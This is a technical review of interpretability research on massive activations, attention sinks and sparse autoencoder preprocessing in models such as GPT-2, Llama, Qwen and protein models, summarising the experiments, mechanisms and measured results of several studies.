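$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 inputs. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, the first term is 2.42. AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and the formula gives 98%, the same as the measured share. The formula fits less well for ESM3, a protein model with a $\gamma$ of about 8 in the layer they studied most. It gives 97% for that layer, but they measured 83%, probably because extreme inputs are more common in ESM3 than in a normal distribution. Across 454 layers of 19 models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents was 0.89.

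Training can in principle repair the damage because an autoencoder's bias can learn the mean, but the bias learns slowly. In three real models with a high $\gamma$, it had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

At the start of training, subtracting the mean cut the share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3. In ESM3, a centered dictionary of 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one of 8,192 captured 73. Rescaling each token's activation vector to a standard length cut the dead share in ESM3 to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary captured fewer concepts than one trained without preprocessing. Rescaling multiplies all of a token's scores by the same number, so it cannot change which latents rank highest at the start.

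Centering failed in one model, Evo1, which was trained on DNA. Four of its 4,096 principal directions contain 99% of the variance, and after centering, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training. Whitening, which rescales the principal directions to equal variance, reduced that share to zero.

Simon and colleagues subtract the mean by setting the autoencoder's bias to the center of the activations before training. This discards nothing, because the reconstruction still includes the offset. However, an outlier dimension that is constant across tokens is represented in the bias rather than in any latent, so a list of active latents omits it.

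Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centering made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia. But these models were small, and the largest Pythia had 410 million parameters. Centering may matter more in larger models, since coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B, for example, is large at most tokens.

### A broken dictionary for birdsong

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* shows how a fix for a specific problem becomes general advice. The guide describes an attempt to train TopK autoencoders on Bird-MAE, a transformer for bird sounds. About 80% of the autoencoders' latents were dead from the start.

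To find the cause, the guide compared 300,000 activation vectors from Bird-MAE with the same number from DINOv3, an image model whose activations seemed normal. One of Bird-MAE's 1,024 coordinates, number 296, ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625. The others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The first MLP layer writes the large value, and no later layer removes it. The model still works because the layer normalization before each later layer has a gain close to zero for that coordinate.

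The fix was to record activations after the layer normalization that precedes the MLP layer, instead of from the residual stream. The guide reports that training then worked normally, but it gives no new figure for dead latents. Its closing lessons make recording after layer normalization a rule for other models, because the residual stream can carry "bookkeeping" values that the model suppresses before using them.

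Coordinate 296 is an outlier dimension, and the symptom matches the mechanism Simon and colleagues describe. Subtracting the mean might have revived most of the latents, but coordinate 296 would still have dominated the squared error because it varied by up to 2,000 while the others varied by about 20.

The guide doesn't mention that the division in layer normalization leaves the outlier in place, and that only the tiny learned gain removes it. A researcher who followed the guide's rule with TransformerLens would still have the outlier, because the library's standard recording point comes before the gain. The lack of a learned gain in ESM3's preprocessing may also explain why rescaling tokens did so little there.

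Collecting activations after layer normalization is sensible for a researcher who wants latents for bird calls, and the dictionary describes exactly the input to the next MLP layer. But coordinate 296 still affects that input by shrinking every other coordinate, and the dictionary has no latent for it. If the coordinate's value rose by half on some recording, the others would shrink by about a third, and the researcher would see many latents weaken together with no visible cause.

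### Latents that respond to length

The length of a token's vector can also decide which latents activate. An ordinary encoder scores a latent by a dot product, which grows with both the vector's length and its alignment with the latent. Naihin and Stambler argue that this measures the wrong thing, since each layer of the model normalizes the vector before reading it. They replaced the score with

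$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

where $x$ is the activation minus the decoder bias. With $a = 1$, this is the ordinary score up to a constant, and with $a = 0$, length has no effect. They let training choose $a$, either once for all latents or separately for each.

They compared the scores on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. The autoencoders used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens. The average here was 80 per token, but tokens with long vectors can take more. To test for recognisable concepts, they measured how well the best single latent could sort texts by properties such as language, topic and profession, over eight data sets.

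| | Ordinary score | Cosine score, shared exponent | Cosine score, one exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Exponent $a$ | 1 (fixed) | 0.26 | 0.08 on average |

Reconstruction was equally good, but the cosine dictionaries contained much better single-latent classifiers. No latent learned an exponent above 0.5.

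Naihin and Stambler then matched latents between the ordinary dictionary and the one with separate exponents. They found 8,661 pairs and 55,789 latents that only the ordinary dictionary had. About these unmatched latents, they found that 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When both dictionaries could use only their matched latents, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0. They conclude that the ordinary dictionary uses most of its capacity for length and never learns many content latents.

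A smaller experiment makes that conclusion less certain. They computed a trained ordinary dictionary's latents with the cosine score, without retraining it. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 76.3%, almost as high as the 76.6% of a dictionary trained with the cosine score. Computing the cosine dictionary's latents with the ordinary score lowered its accuracy to 69.8%. Much of the content was therefore already in the ordinary dictionary's weights, but the length of the vectors obscured it when the latents were computed. However, the swap reduced the share of variance reconstructed from 70.9% to 59.9%.

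Massive activations may account for part of the result. The vectors on which the unmatched latents fired had an average norm of 9,689, about 48 times that of a typical token. Qwen3-8B's massive activations reach norms this large, but its activations on ordinary words do not. Training an ordinary autoencoder without the tokens that carry massive activations would show how much of the gap remains among ordinary words.

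Their figures for long vectors are also hard to reconcile. In the top quarter by length, the ordinary autoencoder's squared error was about 184 times the variance within that quarter, yet it explained 77.0% of the variance overall. If both figures covered the same tokens, the variance per token within the top quarter could be at most about 0.5% of the overall variance per token, which is hard to believe. The two evaluations probably treated extreme tokens differently.

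The advantage was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use layer normalization instead of RMSNorm. The ordinary score did better at classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, with 91.5% against 88.0%. Individual latents were no easier to describe in words. With either score, a language model could predict the activity of about a fifth of them from a short description.

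Reconstruction also requires the activation's length. When latents were scored by cosine alone, with no scaling, 97% of them died and the dictionary explained 0.9% of the variance. Cosines never exceed 1, so the latents could not produce vectors hundreds of units long.

### Scores before and after normalization

Normalization also changes what a good reconstruction score means. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten language models, massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along this one direction. Autoencoders rebuild it almost perfectly, so if it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance,

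$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

They then scored one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries on raw activations and on activations normalized as Gao and colleagues had done. The ratio was 10.9 on the raw activations, which implies that the main direction held about 91% of the variance, and 1.03 on the normalized ones, which implies about 3%. The dictionary's published score on normalized activations is therefore a fair guide to how well it rebuilds ordinary content, but not to whether it can rebuild the length of a token's activation vector.

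Removing the first position has the same effect in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the removal, because other positions also carry massive activations. Normalizing every token does not require knowing which positions carry them.

Delisle and Tan also tested subtracting the main direction before passing the activations to the autoencoder, then adding it back to the reconstruction. This bypass keeps the large component without making the dictionary learn it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the main direction by 37.6% and also lowered the total error. Whitening reduced the error outside the main direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

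The bypass also made the dictionary's most important latents more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then checked whether the top 50 recurred in a dictionary trained from a different random start. In the affected models, the bypass raised the share that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Without it, each run had rebuilt the main direction from a different group of latents, which took up many of the top ranks. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty on the strength of active latents had a similar effect, raising the share from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction. A dictionary can therefore be stable even if its training data include massive activations at full size.

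### Mechanisms that work through size

The case for normalizing is that each layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so the direction of a token's vector should matter far more than its length. Naihin and Stambler tested this without an autoencoder by swapping either the directions or the lengths of the vectors between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence. For most tokens, a dictionary of directions therefore captures nearly everything that matters to the next layer.

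Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalization inside the model turns the vectors of tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant ones, whose keys then attract attention. Dividing each token's vector by its length before training keeps its direction, so a dictionary trained on data that includes the first position can still learn a latent for that direction and capture part of what massive activations do.

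But a layer adds its output to the full stream, not the normalized copy, so the stream's length matters. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 10, the stream turns by 45 degrees. If the stream's length is 3,000, it turns by only 0.2 degrees. A massive activation at the first position therefore means that almost everything later layers write there barely changes the stream's direction, which could help keep the attention sink stable. In a dictionary trained on unit-length vectors, the first position would look the same in every layer, and the reason would not be visible.

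Changes in size are just as hard to find. Suppose an MLP layer doubles a massive activation from 3,000 to 6,000, in a vector whose other coordinates have a combined length of 13. When the vectors before and after the layer are scaled to unit length, the large coordinate is above 0.9999 in both, and the latents barely change. The layer would seem to have done nothing, although a later layer would now have to write −6,000 instead of −3,000 to cancel the activation.

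Researchers can recover much of this by storing the length of each token's activation vector next to its latents. Zeng and colleagues already save each vector's mean and standard deviation because they need them to put reconstructions back into the model. Few circuit analyses would need more than that one extra number per token, but researchers have to include it deliberately because no latent will indicate it.

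## 2024 to 2026: the first position studied directly

The first position is easy to inspect once researchers stop excluding it, because a few values in its residual stream vector are far larger than the rest. Starting in 2024, several groups traced where these values come from and what depends on them.

### Coordinate 447 in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, the model used in the IOI and copy suppression studies, has 768 coordinates in its residual stream. At the first position, coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000, while values at later positions are typically roughly 100 times smaller. Most of the increase comes from the MLP in layer 2, counting from zero.

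Layer normalization then divides the vector by roughly 100. This leaves coordinate 447 at about 28, close to the maximum for a vector with this many coordinates, and most other coordinates near zero. A head's key at the first position is therefore roughly one column of its key matrix multiplied by 28, plus a bias whose effect softmax cancels.

From layer 4 onwards, the queries at nearly all positions point partly along that column, while the keys at later positions mostly point away from it. The first position therefore gets a high score, even though its key in the middle layers is shorter than the others. Its value vector is shorter too, so the heads copy little from it.

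In a test on one short prompt, slightly raising coordinate 447 at the first position, just after normalization, increased attention to that position for 99.9% of heads and attending positions in layers 4 to 11. Lowering it had the opposite effect. The coordinate pushes attention towards the first position, but such small changes can't show how much of the sink depends on it.

### The role of the query bias

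Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, explain why such different queries all favour the same key. Every query in a GPT-2 head includes the same learned bias, $b_Q$. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized vectors at the two positions, then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j) + \text{terms that do not depend on } j$$

The second term gives position $j$ the same advantage whichever token is attending. In most deep layers, this term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

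They trace the advantage to GPT-2's position embeddings, learned vectors that the model adds to each token's initial vector. The first-layer MLP turns the embedding for the first position into a vector with extreme values at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. The query bias and key matrix together also have the most effect at these coordinates.

To test the account, the researchers changed one part of the model at a time and ran it on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position:

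| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 56.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
| Exchange the two positions' MLP-processed position signals | 3.5% |
| Exchange their raw position embeddings at the same point | 55.7% |
| Zero all query biases | 25.1% |
| Skip all MLP layers | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 36.7% |
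| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and very little on the token there. The large coordinates matter, but nearly two-thirds of the attention remains when the keys are computed without them. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model must contribute.

They also say that later MLPs process the position embedding more weakly than the first does, yet coordinate 447 grows most in the third layer. Both could be true if the first MLP creates the pattern and the third enlarges it, but their experiments do not separate the two steps.

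McDougall and colleagues left the query bias out of their analysis of head 10.7, which probably removed much of the first position's advantage over ordinary words. Folding in TransformerLens adds part of the layer normalization bias to $b_Q$, so researchers who repeat the bias test there should also turn folding off.

### How a Llama model recognises position 0

Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which adds no position embedding to the residual stream and leaves the value vectors unchanged. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can identify the first position because of the causal mask. The token there attends only to itself, so each head outputs exactly that token's value vector. At later positions, each head averages several value vectors that point in different directions, so its output is usually shorter.

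They model this with value vectors of length 1 whose dot products average $\alpha^2$. For attention weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of the average is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

At position 0, the sum and the length are both 1. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.25 and a head attends equally to ten tokens, the length is about 0.57. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the average length of the first attention layer's output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.82 at position 1 and 0.59 at position 64. The small gap between the first two positions suggests that length is not the only signal. Peng and colleagues also found that the direction at position 0 was unusually consistent between texts, and almost the same in all of them after two layers.

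The attention sink at the first position can survive without a BOS token. From the third layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, 95.39% of heads gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention with a BOS token, and 95.35% did without one. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, removing BOS reduced the share of such heads across all layers from 87.45% to 1.87%.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested almost every possible first token in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation at position 0, but these tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can produce one at later positions because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers, much as the first token has to.

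### How the MLP writes the large value

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then looked at the MLP layers that turn this signal into a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the second layer's MLP adds the large values and the 31st layer's MLP adds their opposites. In Qwen3-8B, the values appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two.

The MLP in these models computes

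$$y = W_{down}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{gate}h) \odot (W_{up}h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalized input. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If it changes little, the MLP multiplies two linear functions of $h$, so its output grows with the square of the input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that each large output coordinate $k$ of LLaMA2-7B approximately follows

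$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, so they become large together, in fixed proportions. Doubling the input along $s$ makes them four times as large.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues dispute the assumption about SiLU. They compared the vectors entering and leaving SiLU at the first position in six models. In LLaMA2-7B the cosine similarity was 0.97 and the vector's length fell by only 19%, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity was 0.23 and the length fell by 84%. They judged the assumption approximately valid only in LLaMA2-7B.

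In their account, a single coordinate of the MLP's input triggers the massive activation. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first position, where no other coordinate exceeded 2 in magnitude. As this coordinate grows, SiLU shuts off the hidden units whose gate input is negative, and the output of the rest grows with the square of the coordinate. One hidden unit accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients, and its output weights have the pattern of a massive activation. When the researchers fed the MLP random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was at coordinate 894, but not if it was at either of two other coordinates.

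The two accounts are closer than this dispute suggests, because both describe an output that grows with the square of the input, and a single coordinate is a special case of a direction. They may also differ partly because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the RMSNorm gain into the next weight matrix, whereas Mao and colleagues measure the input after the gain, so a coordinate with a large gain stands out more in their data.

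Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, show that the normalization gain can matter. In the layer of Qwen3-4B where the massive activation appears, the first token's normalized vector is concentrated in coordinates with unusually large gains. The MLP then does most of the amplification. They argue that massive activations emerge in one layer, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two layers for Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma 2, which normalizes each layer's output as well as its input, the massive activation builds up gradually.

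Mao and colleagues also tested whether their coordinate controls the attention sink. They overwrote it at the first position in ten sentences and measured attention in the next layer. Normally the first position received 0.89 of the attention on average. This fell to 0.46 when the coordinate was −7.5 or lower, but it stayed near 0.89 for every value above −2.5, including zero, where the coordinate contributes nothing. A strongly negative value can prevent the sink, but the sink doesn't depend on the large positive value, so other coordinates must be able to support it. Some of the remaining 0.46 is unavoidable because early tokens have few others to attend to. With equal attention in a ten-token sentence, the first position would still receive 0.29 on average.

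### From the large value to the sink

After normalization, vectors with massive activations are almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys computed from these vectors usually vary along only one or two dimensions, although a head typically has 128. This makes them easy to separate from other keys. Queries lie closer to these keys than to ordinary ones only in heads with a sink, although the first position's vector is the same for all heads.

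The key is therefore nearly constant even in texts without a BOS token, and whether a head is idle depends on how well its query matches that key.

### Repeated tokens

The way Llama models recognise position 0 fails when a text consists of one repeated token. All the value vectors in a first-layer head are then the same vector $v$, and the attention weights sum to one, so the head returns

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,v = v$$

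at every position. Each copy has the same residual stream as the first token, and the MLP writes a massive activation at all of them. Gu and colleagues found that the sink at the first position disappears on such texts in Llama and Mistral models. GPT-2 avoids the exact tie because its position embeddings make the copies different.

If other text comes before the repeated token, the match is only approximate but improves as the run gets longer. The model can then process ordinary words as if they were first tokens, which causes a known failure on long runs of the same token.

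Even a short run of repeated opening tokens somewhat worsens a model's predictions. Peng and colleagues repeated the opening token up to eight times and measured the loss on the rest of the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, using eight BOS tokens instead of one raised the loss from 3.22 to 3.92. Without BOS, using eight copies of the first real token instead of one raised it from 3.32 to 3.66.

Few circuit studies use such texts, but the rules for training dictionaries handle them poorly. Dropping position 0 removes only one of eight nearly identical vectors. Dropping special tokens removes all eight if the repeated token is BOS, but none if it is a word.

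### Secondary sinks

Sinks can also form deep in a model and far into a text. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined long mathematical reasoning texts. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one text looked ordinary until layer 22. An MLP then turned their vectors towards the BOS token's direction and greatly lengthened them, and the tokens began to attract attention.

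These secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers and usually occur at tokens with little meaning. They appear in several Qwen model families but not in CodeLlama and several others, and they are stronger after training on mathematics. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the BOS sink, which is weakest in the middle layers, where the secondary sinks emerge. This is consistent with the timing, but Wong and colleagues do not test for a causal link.

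Short prompts like those in the IOI study are unlikely to contain secondary sinks. In long reasoning texts, rules based on position or token type will not exclude them. A rule based on vector length can, but only in the layers where the sinks are active.

### A resting place for idle heads

The oldest explanation of the sink is the no-op account that Clark and colleagues proposed for BERT. If it is right, removing the heads that attend most to BOS should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* by setting those heads' outputs to zero without retraining the models. They chose the heads by measuring attention to BOS on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

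| Model | Pruning ratio | Average on eight multiple-choice tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% |

These losses are small, and removing heads chosen by the size of their weights or activations did more damage. Sok and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes any constant vector the heads copy from BOS, whereas mean ablation would have preserved it. The constants from the removed heads evidently matter little on these tests.

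But when Qwen3-4B wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, the same 12.5% pruning cut its accuracy from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. Heads that are inactive during multiple-choice questions may be active during written arithmetic, although small errors could also accumulate over a long answer. Measuring the same heads' attention to BOS on the mathematics problems would help distinguish these explanations.

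If the sink is only where a head puts its attention when inactive, a plot that omits it loses no content but does not show the condition under which the head becomes active. The Qwen result suggests how misleading that can be, since a researcher who saw those heads only on multiple-choice questions could easily dismiss them as useless.

### A limit on mixing

To support their view that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending too much, Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

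$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$ combines the heads' attention weights for one step of the path with the contribution of the residual stream. Attention to the first position leaves less weight for paths between other tokens, so the limit falls. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

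Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in text given to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change affected other tokens' vectors much more when the text had no BOS token. This agrees with the theory, but removing BOS may also disrupt the model in other ways, as it did in the small models they trained with a fixed BOS token.

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts formed many. The theory predicts this, since longer texts contain more tokens to mix.

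Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with 7-billion-parameter models. Increasing the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the share of sinks only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When training counted only predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13.0% without worsening perplexity, and the largest activation grew tenfold to 38,470. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from nearby ones. Training only on late positions should not have removed most of the sinks if their main purpose were to prevent over-mixing in long texts.

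Mistral is another difficult case because its loss fell slightly without BOS, from 2.44 to 2.39, even though nearly all its sinks disappeared. But Peng and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about mixing over long contexts.

The mixing account is compatible with the resting-place account, since an idle head mixes almost nothing. It is also a reason to be careful about leaving out BOS. If the sink limits how far a change to one name spreads, a circuit study that compares matched prompts could identify more heads as involved without BOS than with it.

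### A tag for later layers

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that some sinks carry information. In its "catch, tag, release" mechanism, a group of tokens attends to the same sink, and a head copies the sink's value vector into each of them. Later layers can use this shared vector to recognise the group.

To show that the mechanism can work, they built a small model with two attention layers that averages the numbers after a separator. The first layer tags every number after the separator, and the second averages only the tagged numbers. In Phi-3 Medium, they found an attention head with two sinks. The head's outputs fell into two groups, depending on which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17.

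Their evidence that the model uses the tags is indirect. They compared ways of removing half the weights of Phi-3 Medium. The model pruned with the method that best preserved the sinks also gained more from worked examples in the prompt, which it might use tags to separate. But the methods also differ in many other things they preserve. A more direct test would overwrite the tag on selected tokens without changing any weights.

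Zhang and colleagues limit the proposal to sinks at later tokens and suggest that the earlier explanations are right for the first position. When that position holds a BOS token, its value vector is the same in every text, so the vector cannot describe the text. The amount of attention to BOS can still carry information, because a head adds $A_{i0}W_Ov_0$ to token $i$, and the attention weight $A_{i0}$ varies. In the docstring circuit, for example, head 0.4's attention to BOS indicates how far into the text a token is.

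If sinks tag tokens, excluding them loses content as well as the on-off condition. A plot that hides a later sink would hide the source of the tag, and a dictionary trained without that sink would still represent the tag at other tokens but have no latent for its source. For the first position, the main risk is overlooking heads whose attention to BOS varies gradually instead of switching on and off.

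### A means of rescaling

Qiu and colleagues propose that large values exist to shrink the other coordinates during normalization. Their proposal concerns the massive activation more than the sink. At the first position, this shrinking removes nearly everything specific to the token, so almost any word there can produce the same key.

Peng and colleagues add that a large value makes the vector stable during training. If an update changes the vector $x$ by a small amount $\delta_\perp$ at right angles to it, the normalized vector changes by about $\delta_\perp / r(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the normalization scale. A larger scale makes the vector's direction change less, so heads throughout the model can learn to rely on that direction.

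Sinks can form without rescaling, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, and 61.0% of heads still had sinks, compared with 46.0% in the standard model. A larger activation also does not necessarily strengthen the sink. Training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, tripled the largest activation to 12,275, but the share of heads with sinks fell to 33.8%. Once one coordinate dominates the vector, enlarging it further hardly changes the next layer's input.

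If massive activations serve to rescale the first token's representation, dropping the first position from a dictionary's training data loses little content, because normalization has already removed most of it. Treating the normalization scale as fixed does more harm, because it hides how the massive activation shrinks the token's other coordinates.

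## 2024 to 2026: conventions removed and results compared

If a massive activation works mainly by shrinking the other coordinates during normalization, a model without normalization should not need one. Researchers have now removed normalization from GPT-2, and others have built models whose heads can stay idle without attending to the first position. Comparing these models with ordinary ones is the closest thing to a controlled test of the conventions, although most of the comparisons changed several things at once.

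### GPT-2 without layer normalization

For *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, researchers removed layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the normalization scale with a constant $\bar{\sigma}$, the average scale over a batch of training text:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar{\sigma}} + \beta$$

The remaining operations are all linear, so a researcher can fold them into the neighbouring weights. Replacing every scale at once broke the models beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. They started with the inputs of the MLP layers, then did the attention layers, and finished with the normalization before the unembedding. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

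To keep training stable, the researchers added a penalty that pulled the scale at every position towards an average. They still had to leave the first position and end-of-text tokens out of that average because their scales were consistently larger.

As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of each model for the same number of steps with normalization in place. They measured the loss on a large text collection, after filtering out texts with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data:

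| Model | Original | Further training only | Without layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The penalty is small, but longer training did not remove it. GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few of the texts that the filter excludes. With those texts included, its average loss was 130, but its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. Normalization limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding. Without that limit, an unfamiliar token can probably produce very large logits and a confident wrong prediction.

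GPT-2 can therefore learn to do almost as well with a fixed scale. But the extra training may have taught it another way to do whatever the variable scale did, so the original model may still use that scale.

### The first token without a massive activation

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without normalization, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer. That makes sense, because dividing by a constant would pass the long vector on to the next layer at about seven times the usual size. The penalty on differences in scale also encouraged this change, but the change occurred in runs without the penalty too.

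The attention sinks mostly survived. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The 55.3% figure is for the original model, not the control, so some of the drop could come from further training. The result agrees with experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which changing normalization nearly eliminated massive activations but left most sinks in place.

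In this model, a sparse autoencoder would therefore no longer need to exclude the first token because of the size of its activations. An attention plot would still have a dark first column, though, and hiding that column would still remove the evidence that a head is idle.

### Exact logit attribution, but no better patching

Direct logit attribution holds the final layer normalization scale at its original value. To get a head's exact direct effect, a researcher has to subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and recompute the scale. Across all heads and 1,000 texts, the gap between the attributed effect and the exact effect averaged 49% of the size of the exact effect in the original GPT-2 Small and 58% in the control. Without layer normalization, the gap was zero because the scale is constant.

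The 49% figure probably overstates the error in most circuit studies. It is for the logit of the correct token, whereas the IOI study and many others measure the difference between two logits. A change in scale multiplies all logits by the same factor. With a factor of 1.02, a logit of 15 rises by 0.30, but the IOI study's average logit difference of 3.56 rises by only 0.07.

Attribution patching was a harder test. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Because it needs a separate run for every component, researchers often estimate the result from a gradient instead:

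$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupt}}) \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}})$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $f$ is the model's output, usually a logit difference. The estimate assumes the model is linear between the two activations, and Nanda had identified layer normalization as an especially troublesome source of nonlinearity. The researchers compared the estimate with real patching on 480 IOI prompts, using the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. Removing normalization did not make the estimate more accurate, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. They suspect that the error comes from the model's other nonlinear parts, including softmax and the MLP layers.

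The comparison provides little evidence about the first position, because the two prompts in an IOI pair usually open with the same word. At later positions, it suggests that the poor patching estimates researchers blamed on normalization came mostly from another component.

### Neurons that act through the scale

GPT-2 does have components that work through the normalization scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer and have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. (Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.)

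The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 Small has 768 directions in its residual stream, and about a dozen of them have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Suppose the final residual stream is $u + n$, where $n$ is the part that the unembedding ignores. Leaving out the mean and the bias, the logits are

$$\frac{W_U(u + n)}{S(u + n)} \approx \frac{W_U\,u}{S(u + n)}$$

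where $S$ is the normalization scale. A larger $n$ leaves the numerator alone and raises the denominator, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. If the scale doubles, logits of 10 and 6 become 5 and 3. The first token is still the favourite, but its odds over the second fall from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activation over 25,600 tokens, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect. Direct logit attribution also freezes the scale, so it would miss most of what these neurons do. They found such neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2-7B, which uses RMSNorm.

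Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the model's predictions on the second 100 fell by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes.

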